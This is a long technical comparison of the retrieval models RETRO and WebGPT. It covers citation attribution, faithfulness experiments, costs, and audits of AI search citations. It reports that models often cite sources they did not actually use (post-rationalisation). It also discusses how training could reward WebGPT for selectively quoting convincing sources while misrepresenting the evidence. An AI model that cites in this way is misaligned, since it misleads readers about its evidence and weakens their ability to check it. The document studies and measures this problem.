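In their main example, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies "he was 25 years old". A rater can't check this reply on its own because it leaves out who and when, so the rater first expands it to "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". The source is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives his date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968. It doesn't give his age, but a listener can work it out from the dates, so the statement passes.

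How much a listener may infer from a source is a matter of judgement. For example, a source might list the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes. It supports a total of 558 minutes for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy only if the listener knows that these three films make up the trilogy. Even so, trained raters in the team's studies reached moderate to high agreement.

AIS doesn't cover truth or source quality, which Rashkin and colleagues left to separate measures. WebGPT's labellers required references to be trustworthy, but their standard, unlike AIS, didn't require a reference for common knowledge.

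RETRO's ordinary output fails the first condition, even when it is accurate, because it comes without sources. WebGPT's cited sentences meet the first condition, and whether they meet the second depends on the extracts.

### Support and citation faithfulness

A claim can meet AIS even if the model never used the source. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines a faithful citation as one where the model retrieved the cited document, and the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

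Suppose a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that confirms it. The citation is faithful if the model took the answer from the document. If the model generated the answer from its training and then searched for a document that agreed, the citation is correct but unfaithful, even though the reader sees the same text. This is called post-rationalisation.

If the model answered from memory and then cited a source that agrees, a reader who checks every citation loses little, because the source still supports the claim. The risk is greater for a reader who checks a few citations and trusts the rest, because they assume the model would have answered differently if the sources had disagreed, which isn't true of an answer from memory.

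Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that the company Cohere trained to answer with citations. They gave it questions from Natural Questions with five Wikipedia passages each. They then took a short phrase that the model had cited, usually two to four tokens long, added it to the end of a different document, and ran the model again. The added phrase had no factual context, so they took a citation of the altered document as a sign of post-rationalisation. These are the results for cases in which the phrase reappeared in the new answer:

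| Altered document | Model cited it |
|---|---|
| Random document | 12% |
| Relevant document that the model had not cited | 57% |
| Document that the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The paper's summary describes this as up to 57% of citations being unfaithful, but the experiment measures how often an added phrase attracts a citation, not how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. The team acknowledged assuming, without testing it, that adding the phrase doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer.

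Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and added a control without the planted words. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about him. When Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the Ledger article was still available.

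When Khan and Bhuyan planted words in relevant but uncited passages, the citation moved in 14.0% of cases on Natural Questions, 14.8% and 9.1% on two other sets of Wikipedia questions, and 2.9% on a set based on web text. These figures are well below 57%, but the studies aren't directly comparable because theirs used a different model and counted every case, including those in which the planted words did not reappear.

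They also tested three search agents, including Search-R1, that other teams had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on the web text. The experiment could have detected a change of about seven percentage points. They gave every model a fixed set of passages, so the results don't rule out an improvement when the agents do their own searching.

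Khan and Bhuyan acknowledged that once they had planted the words, the passage did contain part of the claim, so a model instructed to answer from the passages might reasonably cite it. The test shows that citations can follow wording, but it is weaker evidence that the answer came from memory.

Changing a fact gives clearer evidence. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took a number, usually a date, that appeared in both an answer and its passages, replaced it with a false value throughout the passages, and asked the question again. A model that repeated the original value must have relied on its memory. Among the cases they could classify, the smallest Qwen2.5 model did this 1.2% of the time, the largest (14 billion parameters) 13.3%, and Llama-3.1-8B 15.7%. Each of the four largest models tested attached a citation to at least 89% of the claims that repeated the original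 value, even though the passages now gave a different one.

The rate also depends on how implausible the false date is. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rate was 4.6% when the researchers moved a date by two to five years and 16.3% when they moved it by more than a century. The model may be right not to repeat an absurd date, but citing a passage that contradicts its answer is still an error.

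Abbas and colleagues found that an automatic check for support was no better than chance at identifying claims from memory. They argued that such checks can't work, because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That reasoning is sound for ordinary use, but their experiment is poor evidence for it, because the altered passages contradicted the claims from memory and a good check should have caught those claims.

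*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that researchers have to look inside a model to establish whether it used the document it cites, because an answer from memory can be identical to one from the document. The paper uses activation patching, which replaces some of a model's internal values to find which components influence its citations. Neither the RETRO team nor the WebGPT team ran such a test.

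### What RETRO's neighbours reveal

RETRO's operator can list the neighbours of every chunk, edit or remove them, or switch retrieval off. Borgeaud and colleagues argued that this makes the model's output easier to interpret. To find where retrieval helped, they compared the loss on each token with and without it:

gain = L_OFF − L_ON = log( p_ON / p_OFF )

Here p_ON and p_OFF are the probabilities that RETRO[ON] and RETRO[OFF] give to the correct token. A positive gain means that retrieval made the token more probable.

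In one example, the team gave RETRO the opening of *Hamlet*. With retrieval off, it invented dialogue in the right format. With retrieval on, it continued Shakespeare's text. When one retrieved neighbour ran into the opening of *Romeo and Juliet* and the other continued *Hamlet*, RETRO followed *Hamlet*. The long run of identical wording in the output and the *Hamlet* passage leaves little doubt that RETRO used that passage.

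But a retrieved passage can influence RETRO's prediction without supporting the resulting claim. The team also tested RETRO on Wikipedia's article about the 2021 final of Ireland's Gaelic football championship, in which Tyrone played Mayo. Retrieval made the name "Tyrone" much easier to predict, and one of the neighbours contained it, but that neighbour describes the 2018 final. It is good evidence that Tyrone is likely to reach a final, but it would fail AIS as a citation for the 2021 article because it gives no evidence that Tyrone reached that year's final.

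RETRO can even contradict its neighbours. In another sample, a prompt about beavers ended with "They build", and RETRO continued with "their houses called beaver dams in the riverbeds". According to both neighbours, beavers build lodges in ponds. Without retrieval, the model correctly wrote that beavers build dams to create ponds, but it soon drifted to frogs and golden retrievers. Borgeaud and colleagues presented this sample as a success because retrieval kept the text on the subject. A reader who saw the neighbours listed as sources could have thought they supported the false sentence.

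RETRO cannot link a sentence to a neighbour. It retrieves neighbours for each chunk of text, and a chunk can end in the middle of a sentence, so the two parts of that sentence may draw on different passages. Several layers also add retrieved information to vectors that already contain information from the weights and earlier neighbours, so these contributions are no longer separate when RETRO predicts a word.

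Borgeaud and colleagues coloured the words in their samples according to the length of the matching run of text in the retrieved neighbours. The colouring makes copying easy to see, but it misses paraphrase, and a short match may be a coincidence.

Switching retrieval off is also a limited test. Among ten methods that Abbas and colleagues compared on ordinary language models, the best at identifying claims from memory compared the model's predictions with and without the passages. But these methods mainly detected what the model had memorised. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could produce 220 of the original values without any passages, yet in 191 of these cases it followed the altered passage when given one. Similarly, RETRO[ON] may take a fact from a neighbour even when RETRO[OFF] predicts it well.

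Removing one neighbour at a time can also mislead, because the other may contain the same fact. A stronger test would be to replace "Tyrone" with another team in the neighbour and see whether the prediction changes to match. Borgeaud and colleagues mentioned that people can modify neighbours, but for individual words they reported only a comparison between retrieval on and off.

Operators can also delete private or harmful passages from the database. This stops RETRO from retrieving them, but any that were in its training text may still influence its output through the weights.

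### What WebGPT's references reveal

WebGPT's program accepts a quotation only if the text is on the page, and its browsing log records every search and every page the model opened. Nakano and colleagues argued that this makes WebGPT's answers much easier to understand than GPT-3's. But no program checks whether the quotations support the answer.

WebGPT's sample answer about "bad" words shows what a reader can and can't check. Three of its sentences have citations, and the extracts quoted from the sources support all three.

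The answer looks weaker next to the extracts that WebGPT collected but didn't cite. One, from Babbel, explains that swear words come from taboo subjects and names sex as a classic example. WebGPT's answer mentions bathroom functions and insults about religion, skin colour, ability and gender, but leaves out sex. Both cited extracts come from a radio page that centres on an interview with one cognitive scientist. A reader who checked only the citations would find no fault and could easily miss how narrow the evidence was.

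WebGPT finishes collecting extracts before it starts writing, so it can't search for a quotation to fit a finished sentence. This makes post-rationalisation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The model's memory can influence its searches and its choice of passages to quote, and the model may also write a sentence from memory and attach whichever extract agrees.

Nakano and colleagues also worried that citations would make WebGPT's answers look more authoritative than they were. People tend to trust automated systems too much (automation bias), and WebGPT made more mistakes than humans on unfamiliar types of question.

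### Selective quotation and debate

WebGPT's training could make selective quotation worse, because labellers did not have to look for evidence beyond the references. If the model found one page supporting a claim and three against it, an answer quoting only the supporting page could look fully supported. Training would then reward the model for choosing references that labellers find convincing, even when the selection misrepresents the evidence.

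Nakano and colleagues thought WebGPT's tendency to accept a question's assumptions was an early sign of this, although their small experiment on leading questions gave mixed results. They expected the problem to grow with more capable models and with harder or more subjective questions.

They suggested a remedy called debate, which Geoffrey Irving, later a member of the RETRO team, had proposed with two colleagues in 2018. In debate, developers train models to find evidence both for and against a claim, and a person judges the result. For example, a page might report fewer strokes among coffee drinkers but add that the difference disappears once researchers account for smoking. If one model quotes only the first half and its opponent quotes the second, the judge can see the problem without being an expert or reading the whole page. Training models to win such debates should therefore encourage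 them to quote fairly.

Debate would address selective quotation more directly than a stricter check of each extract, because the missing evidence is usually outside the extract. It still depends on the opponent finding that evidence and the judge weighing it correctly. If the search engine returns only poor sources, both sides will argue from them. The WebGPT paper proposes debate but does not test it.

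### One sentence under both designs

The following audit is a constructed example with invented probabilities. Suppose both systems write that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* was released, and both have retrieved the Wikipedia paragraph that gives his date of birth and the album's release date.

A reader of RETRO's text sees only the sentence. They can research it independently, but RETRO's output doesn't lead them to the paragraph.

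RETRO's operator can list the two neighbours. Neighbour A is the Wikipedia paragraph, and B is a passage about the Beatles with no dates. The operator can conclude that A supports the sentence. A search for shared wording matches "25", but this comes from "25 February" and is unrelated to Harrison's age.

To find out what influenced the number, the operator gives RETRO the sentence up to that point and reruns the prediction with different neighbours:

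| Neighbours | Probability of "25" |
|---|---|
| A and B | 50% |
| None | 20% |
| A only | 50% |
| B only | 20% |
| A with 1943 changed to 1941, and B | 48% |
| A with 25 February changed to 23 February, and B | 22% |

Retrieval raises the probability of "25" from 20% to 50%, a gain of log(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.92, all of it due to A. RETRO mostly copied the number from Harrison's birthday. Changing the day of birth removes nearly all of the gain, even though it doesn't change his age. If RETRO had calculated the age, changing the year of birth to 1941 should have made "27" the likely answer, but "25" remains almost as probable.

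The sentence is true, A supports it and A influenced it, so a citation to A would meet all three of Wallat and colleagues' conditions for faithfulness. But RETRO reached the right number by accident, which is apparent only from the edits.

A reader of WebGPT's answer sees the sentence, a reference number, and the extract with its page title and domain. They can subtract the dates and conclude that the extract supports the sentence. To check the context, they have to find the page from its title and domain, and the page may have changed since WebGPT visited it. To learn whether other sources give a different release date, they have to search for themselves.

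WebGPT's operator can also read the log. If the model opened a page with a different date and didn't quote it, the operator can see that the reference is selective. But the log doesn't show whether the model calculated Harrison's age from the extract or reproduced it from its training data. To test this, the operator could change the year of birth in the extract to 1941 and have the model answer again. An answer of 27 would show that it used the extract. This test would be simple because WebGPT writes its answer from only the question and the extracts, but Nakano and colleagues did not report one.

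| Who checks | RETRO | WebGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Can't identify a source | Can judge whether the extract supports the sentence |
| Operator with the records | Can judge whether a neighbour supports the sentence | Can also judge whether the extract fairly represents the pages the model opened |
| Operator who can rerun the model | Can measure each neighbour's influence | Can measure each extract's influence on the answer |

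WebGPT gives readers citations, but these don't prove that the cited sources influenced the answer. RETRO allows causal tests of that influence but provides no citations. Showing readers the passages RETRO retrieves, called neighbours, would only partly help them trace a claim. A 640-token answer has ten chunks, so with two neighbours per chunk the reader would have to search about 20 passages, together four times as long as the answer, with no indication of which passage corresponds to which sentence.

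## What does each design cost to build, run and keep current?

RETRO needs little compute to write each word, but its operator has to store, search and update a 93-terabyte database. WebGPT has no database and gets new facts from the web, but training it took thousands of hours of human work, and its largest version makes 64 attempts at every answer.

### Storing RETRO's database

The full database holds 1,792 billion tokens, or 28 billion chunks of 64. Borgeaud and colleagues put its size at 93 terabytes, about 3.3 kilobytes per chunk. Each entry probably contains:

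768 numbers × 4 bytes + 64 tokens × 4 bytes = 3,328 bytes

The standard version of BERT produces embeddings of 768 numbers, and numbers and tokens are commonly stored in four bytes each. At those sizes, each embedding takes 3,072 bytes and the text of each 64-token chunk takes 256, so 28 billion chunks would take 93.2 terabytes. This breakdown is inferred from the reported total, which it closely matches. If this breakdown is right, the embeddings take up 92% of the space, and the database stores the text of each chunk only once, even though most chunks also serve as the continuation of another.

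kNN-LM needs 15 terabytes for Wikipedia alone because it stores 1,024 numbers for every token. RETRO indexes its Wikipedia text in 215 gigabytes, about 70 times less. At kNN-LM's rate, RETRO's full database would take up about 6.7 petabytes (6,700 terabytes).

Operators can use product quantisation to compress the embeddings for searching. It cuts each embedding into short pieces and replaces each piece with a one-byte code for the most similar piece in a small table. If each piece holds eight numbers, an embedding shrinks from 3,072 bytes to 96, and RETRO's 28 billion embeddings shrink from 86 terabytes to 2.7. The search then compares approximations, so it may miss some of the true nearest neighbours.

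Even the compressed keys are too big to store cheaply on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that usually run language models. According to *Chameleon* (Jiang, Zeller and colleagues, 2023), one terabyte of compressed vectors needs at least 16 NVIDIA A100 GPUs, which together cost about $300,000 in March 2024. RETRO's keys would need more than 40, costing about $800,000. Large systems therefore usually keep their vectors in the memory of ordinary servers.

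### Training RETRO

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, which gives these estimates:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| RETRO | 7.5 billion | 419 billion | 1.9 × 10²² |
| RETRO's baseline | 7.0 billion | 419 billion | 1.8 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ |

Training RETRO took about a seventeenth of the computation used to train GPT-3. Its baseline, which has no retrieval, took about the same, so the saving comes from the smaller model size. Retrieval improved the small model but added about 8% to the computation, plus the work of preparing the database.

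The estimate leaves out several computations, most of them small. The encoder processes four times as many tokens as the decoder, but it has so few parameters that this adds only about 1%. Embedding the whole database with BERT, which has about 110 million parameters, takes roughly 4 × 10²⁰ operations, or 2% of the training total.

The cost of the searches is harder to estimate. A training run of 419 billion tokens contains 6.6 billion chunks, and finding the neighbours of every chunk would take about two years if the searches ran one after another at 10 milliseconds each. Borgeaud and colleagues searched a smaller database for training, and many searches can run at once, but this is still a large job. An estimate based on the model's operations excludes it, along with experimental runs and the collection of the text.

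### How much the search adds when RETRO runs

RETRO's search takes 10 milliseconds, or 0.16 milliseconds for each of the 64 tokens that follow. Borgeaud and colleagues called this negligible compared with the time needed to generate the tokens. Three later studies of the cost of running such systems, led by Wenqi Jiang of ETH Zurich, suggest that the claim is about right for a single user but not for a busy service.

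The Chameleon team measured RETRO-like models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, with a database of one billion vectors. They built special hardware that cut search time to almost nothing. With the largest RETRO-like model, generation steps that included a search ran 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast on this hardware as when an ordinary processor did the search. An ordinary search therefore roughly doubled the time of a step at worst. RETRO searches only once every 64 tokens, so searching would add about 2% to its total time. Searching every eight tokens would add about 14%.

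A busy service is different because one chip can write for many users at once. It reads the model's weights from memory once per token, and that single reading serves everyone in the batch. Each user's text still needs its own search, and the amount of data that a search reads is roughly:

bytes per search = number of vectors × bytes per vector × share of vectors scanned

With RETRO's 28 billion keys at 96 bytes each, scanning 0.1% of them means reading 2.7 gigabytes. Jiang, Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *RAGO*, simulated a data centre with chips that read 2,765 gigabytes per second and servers that read 460. The following estimate applies those speeds to an 8-billion-parameter model with one byte per parameter, and counts only the time spent reading memory:

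| | One user | 64 users at once |
|---|---|---|
| Chip time to write 64 tokens for each user | 185 ms | 185 ms |
| Server time to search once for each user | 6 ms | 370 ms |

For one user, the search adds about 3% to the time it takes to generate the text. For 64 users, the search takes twice as long as generating the text. Adding servers shortens the wait but costs more.

The simulation gave similar results. Its database had 64 billion vectors, more than twice as many as RETRO's, and needed at least 16 servers to hold the compressed vectors in memory. With an 8-billion-parameter model and one search per question, retrieval accounted for 86% of the time, weighted by the hardware in use, when the prompt and answer had 128 tokens each, and 31% when the prompt had 2,048 tokens and the answer 512. RETRO would search several times during a 512-token answer.

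The extra computation for retrieval reduces the benefit of using a smaller model. In the simulation, an 8-billion-parameter model with retrieval handled only 1.5 times as many questions per chip as a 70-billion-parameter model without it. The smaller model's system had to run the search and then process a 512-token prompt full of retrieved passages, while the larger model processed only a 32-token question. RETRO instead puts its passages through a small encoder, which should take less computation, but it still has to run the search.

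Grouping searches makes the servers more efficient but slows writing, because a text that is ready to search has to wait for others. RAGO simulated 64 texts and assumed that the search itself took no time. Writing still took up to 2.77 times as long when every search was held until 64 texts were ready, but only 1.14 times as long with groups of 16.

*PipeRAG* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reduced the waiting by starting each search before the current chunk was complete, so the search used slightly older text but ran while the model was still writing. On databases of up to 200 billion tokens, PipeRAG was up to 2.6 times as fast as RETRO at the same perplexity. Running two tasks side by side can at best halve the time they take, so part of the gain must come from other changes, such as adjusting how often the system searched and how much of the database it scanned. Still, a gain this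 large means that searching took up much of RETRO's time in at least some of the tests.

Frequent searching can require even more computation in systems that put passages in the prompt. *Towards Understanding Systems Trade-offs in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Model Inference* (2024) reported that design choices such as how often a system searches changed its total response time by nearly two orders of magnitude. When new passages go at the start of a prompt, the model normally has to reprocess all the text after them. RETRO avoids this because its neighbours enter through separate layers, so the decoder can keep its earlier calculations. These layers did little for accuracy in later tests, but they reduce the computation needed for repeated searching.

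### The human work behind WebGPT

Nakano and colleagues reported how long each task took on average, which gives the total:

| Task | Number | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations of browsing and answering | 6,209 | 15 | 1,552 |
| Comparisons of two answers | 21,548 | 10 | 3,591 |
| Total | | | About 5,100 |

The contractors' work on WebGPT amounts to about two and a half years of full-time work for one person. At an assumed $30 an hour, it would cost around $154,000. This estimate excludes the paid trial periods, the researchers' own checks of the contractors' work and the separate comparisons with Reddit answers.

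More human data would have improved WebGPT, but slowly. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.8%, while doubling its parameters raised it by only about 0.4%. Doubling the final set of comparisons would have taken another 3,600 hours of work. This is why later teams wanted to replace human labels with machine-written examples or questions with known answers.

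WebGPT also depends on GPT-3, whose pretraining took about 17 times as much computation as RETRO's. OpenAI had already trained GPT-3 and used it for many other purposes, so attributing all of that computation to WebGPT would be misleading. A team without such a model would have to train one or get one from someone else.

### The computation behind each WebGPT answer

Each attempt can include up to 100 browsing actions, so the 64 attempts behind one answer can include up to 6,400, and the model has to read the description of the browser again for each action. The attempts can run at the same time, so the user doesn't have to wait 64 times as long, but the operator pays for all of them.

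Nakano and colleagues studied how best to use a fixed amount of computation per answer, which can go towards a larger model or more attempts by a smaller one (best-of-n sampling). They plotted the validation reward model's score against the number of operations for different combinations of model size and number of attempts. They then estimated which combinations were efficient, meaning that no other combination scored higher with fewer operations. It was generally efficient to use some best-of-n sampling, but not too much. The three final WebGPT models were all efficient combinations.

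If the cost is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of attempts, the three models compare as follows:

| Parameters | Attempts | Parameters × attempts | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 760 million | 4 | 3 billion | 1 |
| 13 billion | 16 | 208 billion | 68 |
| 175 billion | 64 | 11,200 billion | 3,700 |

By this measure, 16 attempts by the middle model use slightly more compute than one attempt by the largest. Since the middle model with 16 attempts was in the efficient group, it should have scored at least as well as the largest model with one. Beyond that point, an operator with more compute does better by moving to the largest model than by adding attempts to the middle one.

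Reinforcement learning moves some of the computation from answering to training. It improved WebGPT's answers less than best-of-64 did, but it needs only one attempt per answer. Nakano and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning helps when computation per answer is limited.

The largest version of WebGPT uses about 1,500 times as much compute per word as RETRO, even without counting browsing, because its model is 23 times the size and it writes 64 versions of every answer. This comparison covers only compute, and RETRO's text comes without the research and references that WebGPT provides.

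### Updating and deleting RETRO's text

Borgeaud and colleagues suggested that updating the database might be enough to keep RETRO current, and that this would take orders of magnitude less computation than training a new model. The arithmetic supports the second claim. Embedding a billion tokens of new text takes about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, less than a ten-thousandth of RETRO's training. Because BERT is frozen, the existing keys remain valid when new ones are added. Replacing BERT with a better embedder would mean recomputing every key, but even that would take only about a fiftieth of the computation used to train RETRO.

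The harder part is deciding what the database should contain. The operator has to collect new documents and remove outdated ones, or RETRO may retrieve last year's dates along with this year's. Popular facts appear on many pages, so removing one page is rarely enough. Updating the database also doesn't change the model's weights, so RETRO may not follow a new passage that conflicts with what it learned in training, especially since it seems to rely too little on its encoder.

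Deleting a document from RETRO's database has the same weakness, since the document may survive in the weights. This matters because RETRO can copy private text directly from its database. RETRO trained on 419 billion tokens and retrieved from 600 billion during training, so at least 730 billion of the database's 1.75 trillion tokens, or about two-fifths, can't have influenced the weights. Deleting a document from that part removes it completely, unless a copy exists elsewhere.

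Borgeaud and colleagues suggested addressing this problem with differential privacy, a training method that adds noise to limit how much any one document can affect the weights. They also suggested adding private data to the database only when the model is in use. Deleting that data later is much more reliable if the operator has kept it out of training.

### WebGPT's dependence on a search engine

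WebGPT can answer questions about recent events without any work by its operator, because a search company finds and indexes new pages. The operator can't delete a harmful page from the web but can block it, just as the browser program already blocks Reddit and Quora.

This convenience depends on the search company. When Microsoft retired the Bing service that WebGPT used, it gave developers three months to find a replacement. The shutdown covered every price tier, though larger customers such as the search engine DuckDuckGo would reportedly keep their access. According to Thurrott's *Microsoft is Retiring Bing Search APIs* (2025), Microsoft recommended that developers use the Bing search built into its Azure AI Agents product. That alternative costs 40% to 483% more, according to PPC Land.

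Changing search engines could also affect the quality of WebGPT's answers. Its demonstrators all used Bing, so an operator would have to check that the model still searched well with another engine. Even the same search engine may return different pages from one day to the next, which makes tests hard to repeat under the same conditions. RETRO's database stays the same until its operator changes it.

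Best-of-n multiplies search fees along with computation. If a provider charged $10 per 1,000 searches and each attempt made three, one attempt would cost 3 cents in fees and 64 attempts would cost $1.92. Fees also matter during training, which is one reason Chen and colleagues trained their agents in simulation.

### Paying for the checking

OpenAI paid labellers to check WebGPT's answers during training, but after that readers have to check the answers themselves. Labellers took ten minutes to compare two answers, so a reader might need around five minutes to check one answer against its extracts. A thorough check would probably take longer, since labellers could usually skip most of the steps.

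| | RETRO, 7.5 billion parameters | WebGPT, 175 billion parameters, best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | About 1.9 × 10²² operations of training, and a 93-terabyte database | About 5,100 hours of human work, and access to GPT-3 |
| Cost per answer | One answer from a small model, with a search every 64 tokens | 64 answers from a large model, each with up to 100 browsing actions, and search fees |
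| Cost of updating | The operator collects and embeds new text and removes old text | The search company updates its index and sets the price |
| Who bears the cost of checking | The reader, by independent research, or the operator, by inspecting neighbours | Paid labellers during training, then the reader, with the help of extracts |

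## How often do cited sources support what AI search tools say?

In audits published between 2023 and 2026, from about one in ten to well over half of the statements or citations failed a check for support. Much of this range comes from differences in what the auditors counted. Most links now lead to real pages, but those pages often lack the facts the answer attributes to them.

### Citation recall and precision

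Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures of how well an answer cites its sources:

citation recall = statements that their citations fully support / all statements about the world

citation precision = citations that support their statement / all citations

Both use the AIS standard to judge support. Every statement about the world needs a citation, even one as obvious as "The Pope is Catholic." A citation that supports only part of a statement counts towards precision if the statement's citations together support all of it and no single one does.

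Here is a constructed answer of five sentences about an imaginary railway bridge:

| Sentence | Cited pages | Full support | Supporting citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1931. | A gives the date | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| It is 420 metres long and has two tracks. | B gives the length, C the number of tracks | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| It cost twice as much as planned. | A puts the overrun at 50% | No | 0 of 1 |
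| Workers repainted it in 2008. | None | No | None |
| About 200 trains cross it each day. | C gives this figure, D is about another bridge | Yes | 1 of 2 |

Citation recall is 3/5, or 60%, and citation precision is 4/6, or 67%. Removing the bad citation from the third sentence would raise precision to 80% and leave recall unchanged. If the tool cited all four pages after every sentence, recall would still be 60%, but precision would fall to 20%. Neither measure depends on whether a sentence is true, and the bridge may well have been repainted in 2008.

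### Four search engines in 2023

Liu and colleagues tested four commercial products in February and March 2023, and named WebGPT and GopherCite among similar research systems. They gave each product 1,450 queries, including past Google searches, questions from ELI5 and essay questions from an Oxford college's entrance exam. Thirty-four crowd workers who had passed a qualification test judged the answers. Three workers judged each answer in a sample, and pairs of them agreed more than 82% of the time on every type of judgement.

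| Search engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Usefulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

The average recall of 51.5% is the best-known result, but it includes YouChat, which often gave no citations. The other three engines average 65%. Recall was only 44.3% on the essay questions, probably because few web pages answer such questions directly, so the engines wrote sentences without evidence.

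Engines that stayed closer to the wording of their sources had higher precision but sometimes gave worse answers. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied passages about biological evolution, which didn't answer the question even though its citations supported what it said.

### Medical and news answers in 2025

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, tested seven language models on 800 medical questions and used an automated checker, SourceCheckup, to judge the resulting 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. The checker's judgments matched doctors' 88% of the time in the preprint, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024). Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of responses were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search,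 nearly half of responses and about 30% of individual statements were not fully supported.

Measuring support per response is stricter than measuring it per statement, because a single unsupported statement fails the whole response. If each of GPT-4o's statements had an independent 70% chance of being supported, a response with five statements would have been fully supported only 17% of the time (0.7⁵). More than half of its responses were fully supported, so the unsupported statements were probably concentrated in a minority of responses.

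For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers, a serious sourcing problem in 31% and major accuracy problems in 20%. The sourcing figure covers missing, misleading and incorrect attributions, so it is not comparable to a rate of unsupported statements. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of its sourcing. The journalists knew the subject well, but they worked for organisations that compete with these assistants for readers.

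The Tow Center for Digital Journalism ran a narrower test, of whether a tool can identify the source of a passage. In 2025, its researchers gave eight tools extracts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address (Columbia Journalism Review, *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*). They chose extracts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original in its first three results. *AI search engines are confidently wrong more than half the time* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the tools were wrong more than 60% of the time. Some of the publishers blocked the tools' crawlers, which could explain why a tool failed to find an article, but the tool could still have declined to answer instead of giving a wrong answer.

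### Three audits of Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are the generated summaries that Google places above its search results. Three teams audited them in 2026 and got very different results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, used trending searches from March and April. The AI company Oumi ran a test for the *New York Times* on SimpleQA's short factual questions, which Webb (2026) described in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, submitted health questions in September. All three used automated checkers:

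| | Xu and colleagues | Webb | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overviews | 7,491 | 1,609 | 3,474 |
| Claims or statements checked | 98,020 | 4,876 | 12,175 |
| Evidence that counted | Any page cited in the overview | Only the passages that the links pointed to | The pages cited for that statement |
| Comparison of checker with people | Matched 98 of 100 verdicts | About 3% false negatives on 25 overviews | Matched 81 of 100 verdicts |
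| Share without support | 11% | 33% | 43%, after correction |

The audits' different rules for what counts as support probably explain part of the gap. If an overview attributes a claim to one page but only another of its cited pages supports it, the claim passes the first audit and fails the third. In Oumi's test, support elsewhere on the same page didn't count.

The questions also differed in length. Half of the health questions had 31 words or more, while 72% of the trending searches that produced an overview had five or fewer. Health as a topic can't be the whole explanation, because Xu and colleagues found support for 95% of claims in their own health category, although that category contained only 74 overviews.

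Their 11% combines the 7% of claims that no cited page mentioned with the 4% that a cited page contradicted or on which the cited pages disagreed. The total may be too high, since the team couldn't check social media and video pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5%. The team also counted weather forecasts as failures when the page had changed by the time they saved it.

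Merging these results would be misleading. Xu and colleagues found that 42% of the overviews they checked had support for every claim, and Oumi found that 39% of the overviews it checked were both correct and fully supported. These rates per overview are similar only because the overviews in the first study contained about 13 claims each, while Oumi's contained about three.

Oumi also used 158 questions to compare two versions of the Gemini model behind the overviews. With the newer version, the share of correct overviews rose from 89% to 94%, but the share that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. Oumi sells tools for building checkers like the one it used. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't represent real searches. These concerns matter less for the comparison between versions, because both answered the same questions.

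### How far to trust an automated checker

A checker's mistakes can move the result a long way, but researchers can correct for them if they measure them first. Agnoli and colleagues used HallOumi, a public classifier from Oumi, and had people judge 100 of the same statements. The people found support for 67. HallOumi accepted 51 of those 67 and 3 of the other 33. If the true share of supported statements is p, HallOumi should therefore accept:

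accepted share = (51/67) · p + (3/33) · (1 − p)

It accepted 47.1% of the full set. Solving for p gives the team's corrected estimate that 56.7% of cited statements were supported and about 43% were not. The correction depends on only 100 human judgements, and the 95% confidence interval for p runs from 45% to 69%.

A high rate of agreement can also be meaningless. If 89% of claims have support, a checker that approved everything would agree with people 89% of the time. Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by testing 20 verdicts of each of five kinds, including that no source mentioned the claim and that a source contradicted it. Both of the checker's errors overstated the support for a claim, and people confirmed all 60 failures it flagged.

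HallOumi's 81% is close to the lowest agreement between human judges in the 2023 audit, so it may be little worse than a single crowd worker. Unlike a crowd worker's errors, though, HallOumi's mostly went in one direction, so they don't cancel out over thousands of statements.

### Deep research reports

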